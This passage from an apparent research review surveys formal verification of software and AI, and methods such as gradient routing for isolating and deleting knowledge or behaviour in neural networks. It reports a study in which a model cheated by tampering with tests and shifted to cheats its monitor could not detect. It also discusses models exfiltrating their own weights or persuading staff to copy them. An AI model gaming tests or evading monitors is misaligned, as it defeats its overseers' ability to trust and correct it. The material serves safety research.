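*From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann's letter in SoTA Letters, describes an encouraging precedent. Between 2012 and 2017, the US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme that built verified flight-control software, including some for a crewed helicopter, and expert attackers couldn't break it.

### Proofs get cheap

Cost used to be the simplest objection to all of this. By ARIA's estimate, verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly a line and a half per working day. (Anthropic gives 20 person-years.)

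AI has advanced formal proof faster than almost anyone expected. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which mathematicians had been working to formalise for years. The proof is 13 million lines long. The following month, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Those proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, 2026).

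Nobody has to read all 180 million lines, which would be impossible. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because a small, verified program checks the proof and rejects anything invalid. This check is close to an independent backup, which teams of language models struggle to provide. The checker applies fixed logical rules, so there is no reason to expect it to make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the proof.

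Russell had proposed a similar idea in his talk, a "formal oracle" whose only job would be to choose the next valid step in a proof, so it could not lie or manipulate anyone. He also suspected that large language models were a detour, but two years later they are doing much of the work that his programme needs.

The new proofs establish far less than the seL4 proof, however. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 small test programs that feed data into the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a modelled processor and operating system. Each proof establishes that the program exits without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A compression library that always returned the wrong file could still pass. The seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification requires.

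AI can also prove stronger claims. Ammann's letter describes a project in which a general-purpose model rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. She also cites a 2025 benchmark in which models received only a specification and had to write code and prove it correct. They succeeded on 82% of tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in Lean.

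### Where exact models run out

Critics reply that easy proofs of software do little to solve the harder part of the problem. Every instruction in a programming language has, or can have, an exact meaning, but hospitals and economies have no such definition. ARIA concedes in its call for proposals that the problem already exists in computer hardware. Manufacturers usually use hundreds of pages of prose to describe how a processor behaves, and the ambiguities become apparent when two chips behave differently.

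To prove that an AI system controlling the drips in a hospital ward never gives a patient a fatal dose, engineers would need to model each patient's kidneys, the other drugs in their blood and what the nurse who changes the bags does. A conservative model could assume that every patient is as frail as the frailest one, but the permitted dose might then be too low to treat anybody else.

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI would make a narrower claim, such as that engineers can prove a drip never runs faster than the rate a doctor entered. Such a proof is well worth having, although it would not catch a misplaced decimal point in that rate.

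Ammann's plan also includes monitors that compare events with the world model while the system runs. If the tank's level rises when the pump is off, the model is wrong, and a backup controller can take over before anyone knows why. She lowers the aim further for economic and climate models, where she does not seek to certify an AI system that acts by itself, and the proofs may show only that a model is consistent, not that it is correct. This is reasonable, but it gives up the strongest form of the guarantee where a powerful AI system could do the most damage.

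Somebody also has to turn a plain-language requirement into a formal one. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) collects results on how well language models do this. In a logic for statements about time, such as "the pump is always off when the tank is full", more than 90% of the translations were grammatical, but between 44% and 86% had the right meaning, depending on how the researchers handled ambiguity. In a language for planning problems, 96% were grammatical, but only 25% to 34% had the right meaning.

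A proof checker can't catch errors in the specification, because a proof of the wrong requirement can still be valid. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce, and ARIA is funding tools that help people find gaps in them.

A more abstract objection comes from computing theory. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves that no universal procedure can certify highly expressive AI systems infallibly, completely and in a practical amount of time. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents a related theorem about gatekeepers for AI agents. Supporters can accept both results, because a gatekeeper can reject any system it fails to certify, even a safe one, as long as it approves enough useful systems.

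Russell agrees that "safe" is too vague to prove. He suggests that regulators start with red lines, such as AI systems copying themselves without permission, breaking into other computers or advising terrorists on biological weapons. The first two are events inside computers, so a formal definition is at least conceivable. The third depends on what a text would enable its reader to do, and nobody knows how to write that as a specification.

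Nobody can yet use the billions of numbers inside a language model to prove even that it will not copy itself. Engineers could instead try to prove that the computers around the model give it no way to send those numbers out. This would be a large software proof, of a kind that has recently become easier to produce. It would not rule out the model persuading an employee to make the copy. In its call, ARIA excludes such deception from the attacks it hopes to eliminate, and estimates that attacks on code and hardware alone account for only 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

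## Building separable parts into a trained network

The proof about the water tank held regardless of what the controller's network did, because a simple rule limited the network's output. No simple rule can stop a language model from explaining how to make a pathogen, since people can ask in endless ways and most answers about viruses are harmless. Some researchers therefore try to concentrate certain knowledge or behaviour in a part of the model that they can find and remove, while still training the model end to end.

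### Modules that nobody designed

Trained networks develop some structure of this kind by themselves. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) divided the neurons of small image classifiers into groups with strong connections within groups and weak ones between them, much like Simon's nearly decomposable systems. Networks pruned of their weakest connections late in training were often more modular than about 99.7% of comparable random networks. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues found in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023) that neurons in language models mostly specialise in one function, and that the grouping by function settles early in training.

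A part of a network that looks separate in the wiring may not do a separate job. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that removing connections from a vision network made its weights more modular without making its computation simpler. The part needed to recognise a given class of image used at least as large a share of the remaining connections as it had of the original ones.

Mixture-of-experts models seem to have built-in modules. Each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a learned router sends each token to a few of them, perhaps 8 out of 128, which saves a great deal of computation. Despite their name, the experts don't necessarily specialize in subjects such as medicine or law. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), which describes an early open model of this type, found that the router chose nearly the same mix of experts for biology abstracts as for philosophy. The router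 was much more consistent in how it assigned indentation in computer code.

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) took, for each expert, the 20 text features that best predicted when the router would pick it, and sorted these features by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert with a single subject would have all 20 features in one cluster. In the two models they tested, an expert's features fell into about 11 clusters on average, compared with 16.6 for a random assignment. They suggest two reasons why experts don't specialize in one subject. Unrelated subjects rarely come up together, so they can share an expert without interfering. Developers also train the router to keep all the experts equally busy, so if a batch of text covers only a few subjects, the router has to spread each subject over many experts.

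Experts specialize by subject, but too weakly to be used as modules. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) identified the experts most associated with each subject and found that the router sent them between 4 and 26 percentage points more of that subject's text than of other text. When Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to each subject, a standard model's exam scores fell by 10 percentage points.

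They then trained a model in which all the tokens of a document had to share one pool of experts. Its scores fell by only 1 point under the same restriction, and the complete model performed about as well as a standard one, so developers can train for modularity with little loss in performance. However, the experiment shows only that the chosen experts are enough for a subject. Removing a dangerous subject also requires that the remaining experts contain little knowledge of it.

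### Choosing where a network learns

Normally the gradients, or corrections, from each training example can change every parameter in a network, so what it learns about viruses ends up all over it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply the corrections by a mask that depends on the example. In the simplest form, a parameter θ with gradient g and step size η changes by

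θ ← θ − η m g,

where m is 1 if the parameter may learn from this example and 0 if it may not. For a text about viruses, the developer sets m to 1 in a reserved region and 0 elsewhere. The whole network still helps to predict the text, but only the reserved region learns from it. After training, the developer deletes the region.

In the clearest demonstration, a network compressed each image of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and reconstructed the image from them. Cloud and colleagues routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 to the rest. They then trained a second network to reconstruct images from the last 16 numbers alone. The second network reconstructed 5 to 9 but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This separation is difficult to achieve because a network trained on only half the digits normally learns to encode the other half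 too.

Their largest test used a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 tokens, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers, then deleted those neurons. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by 1.69 on biology texts relevant to weapons and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The network still ran, but semantic modularity also requires the remaining parts to stay correct, and the deletion raised the loss more on ordinary text than on the biology texts it targeted.

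A short round of training on web text repaired most of the general damage. Cloud and colleagues then simulated an attack by retraining the model on two of the biology texts. Its loss ended up 0.18 higher than the original model's on biology and 0.03 higher on web text. This means that the probability it gave the correct next token was, as a geometric average, about 17% lower on biology and 3% lower on web text. The result shows that the removal was targeted, but a model that is 17% worse at predicting virology texts may still know a lot of virology.

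### Labels that miss half the data

A developer who can label all the dangerous text could leave it out of training, so gradient routing is most useful when the labels are incomplete. In a smaller experiment, Cloud and colleagues tried to remove a model's knowledge of children's stories that mention forests or trees. When every such story was labelled, filtering them out of the training data held up best against retraining. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the knowledge than filtering did, although the model's performance on other stories fell as the amount of routed text grew.

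The proposed explanation is an effect called absorption. Once the reserved region has learned about forests from labelled stories, it also helps to predict unlabelled stories about forests. The network then makes smaller errors on those stories, so the other parameters learn less about forests from them.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues developed a stricter version, selective gradient masking, in Anthropic's fellows programme (*Beyond Data Filtering*, 2025). The method blocks the corrections at the parameters themselves, so less information leaks out of the reserved region. It also switches the region off while the model trains on some of the text known to be harmless, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.

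To measure leakage, they trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Leakage shrank as the model grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

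Shilov and colleagues then trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. The labels came from Wikipedia's own classifier and were imperfect, since an article about medicine can contain plenty of biology. They compared this model with one trained without biology articles and another trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. Their model was worse at biology than both filtered models, but better at the neighbouring subjects than the more strictly filtered one. Its general performance fell by about as much as if 5% of the training computation had been wasted.

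The model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to catch up with an ordinary model on biology, the same amount as the strictly filtered model needed. A model that had learned biology normally and then undergone a standard "unlearning" procedure needed only 13 million. The original training data contained about 137 million tokens labelled as biology, so an attacker would need roughly two-thirds of that amount to restore the model's biology knowledge, compared with a tenth for the unlearned model. This is good evidence that little biology remained elsewhere in the network, but the model tested was hundreds of times smaller than commercial ones.

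### Sixteen models from one

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its system, GRAM, gives a model one small module each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language that stands in for sensitive code. A developer can switch each module on or off, so one training run produces 16 versions of the model. A vetted laboratory could get a version with the virology module while everyone else gets one without it.

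The removal score compares the reduced model with an ordinary model at different points in its training. A score of 0.6 means that the reduced model predicts text on a subject as well as the ordinary one did 60% of the way through training. In a test on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.61 on a deleted topic, and a model trained without the topic scored 0.65. Even perfect filtering leaves a high score in this test because much of predicting a story depends on general knowledge of language.

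In an 800-million-parameter model trained on real scientific text, GRAM's results matched those of filtering on both the kept and the removed subjects. When half the labels were missing, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering. Roland and colleagues also retrained the models on about half a million tokens of each removed subject, and GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering. But half a million tokens is only about 1% of the ordinary model's training text on that subject, so the test represents an attacker with few resources.

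The results held from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the gap between an ordinary model and one without virology widened with size. However, each of the two largest sizes had only one run, and one of the 5-billion-parameter results was anomalous. A simpler method, which trains a model on general text only and then adds a small adapter for each subject, did nearly as well in most tests. The adapters interfered with one another when several were active, whereas GRAM's modules worked together even though the team had never trained them all at once.

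Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not applied GRAM to any of its production models and is "not sure it ever will be". It also describes a deeper problem, that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate. The modules divide knowledge by the subject of the training text, but designing a vaccine and designing a pathogen draw on much of the same virology, so switching off the module that holds it takes away both abilities.

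### Removing a habit of cheating

The same method can isolate behaviour. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles in which it could cheat by tampering with the test. Their monitor detected only the crudest of three ways to cheat. When they penalised the cheating it detected, the model switched to a kind the monitor could not detect, and used that kind in about 26% of attempts.

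They then left the reward alone and used the monitor only to decide where the model learned. When the monitor flagged a cheat, training on it could change only a removable set of extra neurons. The trained model cheated in up to 38% of attempts, but almost never after they deleted those neurons, and it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles honestly than before training. Since cheats that escaped the monitor earned no more reward than those it caught, training gave the model no incentive to hide them. Google DeepMind's small training run lacked this protection, and grading the model's visible reasoning made it mention its cheats less often.

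In a test with a 32-billion-parameter model, half of the example solutions to coding tasks were cheats, and only a fifth of the cheats were labeled. When prompted to cheat, the finished model did not cheat on any of 99 tasks, while a model trained on perfectly filtered examples cheated about 30% of the time. These results come from a single run, and most methods produced little cheating without the prompt.

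Ward and colleagues found that the separation can also fail in two ways. Useful skills may end up in the removable neurons and be lost with them, and cheats unlike the labelled ones may remain in the rest of the network. They also found only weak evidence for absorption. In the puzzles, the model may have ignored the subtler cheats because the crude one already worked.

### What the remaining network can rebuild

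Even a perfect deletion may not last if training continues. Removing something useful creates errors, and further training can reduce them by rebuilding what was removed. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) proves for a simplified network that this rebuilding starts with the first training step, and that the step is larger the more the network had relied on the missing feature. Developers usually keep training a language model after it has learned to predict text, for example to make it follow instructions, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether that later training would preserve the separation or gradually undo it.

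Someone can also give a model the missing knowledge without any training by pasting a virology textbook into the conversation. Roland and colleagues reply that a company running the model on its own computers can watch for this, and that the attacker at least has to supply the textbook. Monitoring and control over later training don't help once the company has published the model's parameters for anyone to download.

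Replacing a part is harder than removing one. GRAM's modules learn alongside one shared network, so engineers who retrained that network would probably have to retrain the modules too. This is expected from Sculley and colleagues' account of learned parts. Gradient routing offers some containment, but little of the local repair that engineers expected from modules.

### Networks with most of the wires cut

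Gradient routing controls where a network stores some knowledge, but the reserved region is as hard to interpret as the rest. OpenAI researchers tried to make the computation itself interpretable in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). They trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, leaving only about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. With so few connections, a neuron can't easily serve many functions at once.

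In Python, quoted text must end with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. One sparse model does this with a circuit of nine connections, in which one neuron detects the opening mark, another records its kind, and a third component copies that record to the end of the text. When Gao and colleagues froze everything outside such circuits at its average activity, the models could still do the corresponding tasks. When they removed only the circuits, performance collapsed. Averaged over 20 simple tasks, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

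The researchers also predicted a fault by reading a circuit. One model judged how deeply a list was nested by averaging the number of opening brackets over the text so far. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close the list wrongly, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Repairing the fault would be harder than predicting it, because the main parts of that circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and changing the averaging could affect other tasks.

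Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. They suggest training a sparse model to imitate an ordinary one on a narrow but important subject, such as deception, and studying the copy. In an early test, they changed a sparse copy's internal record of which quotation mark had opened the text, then made the corresponding change in the original model. The original became much more likely to close the text with the other mark.
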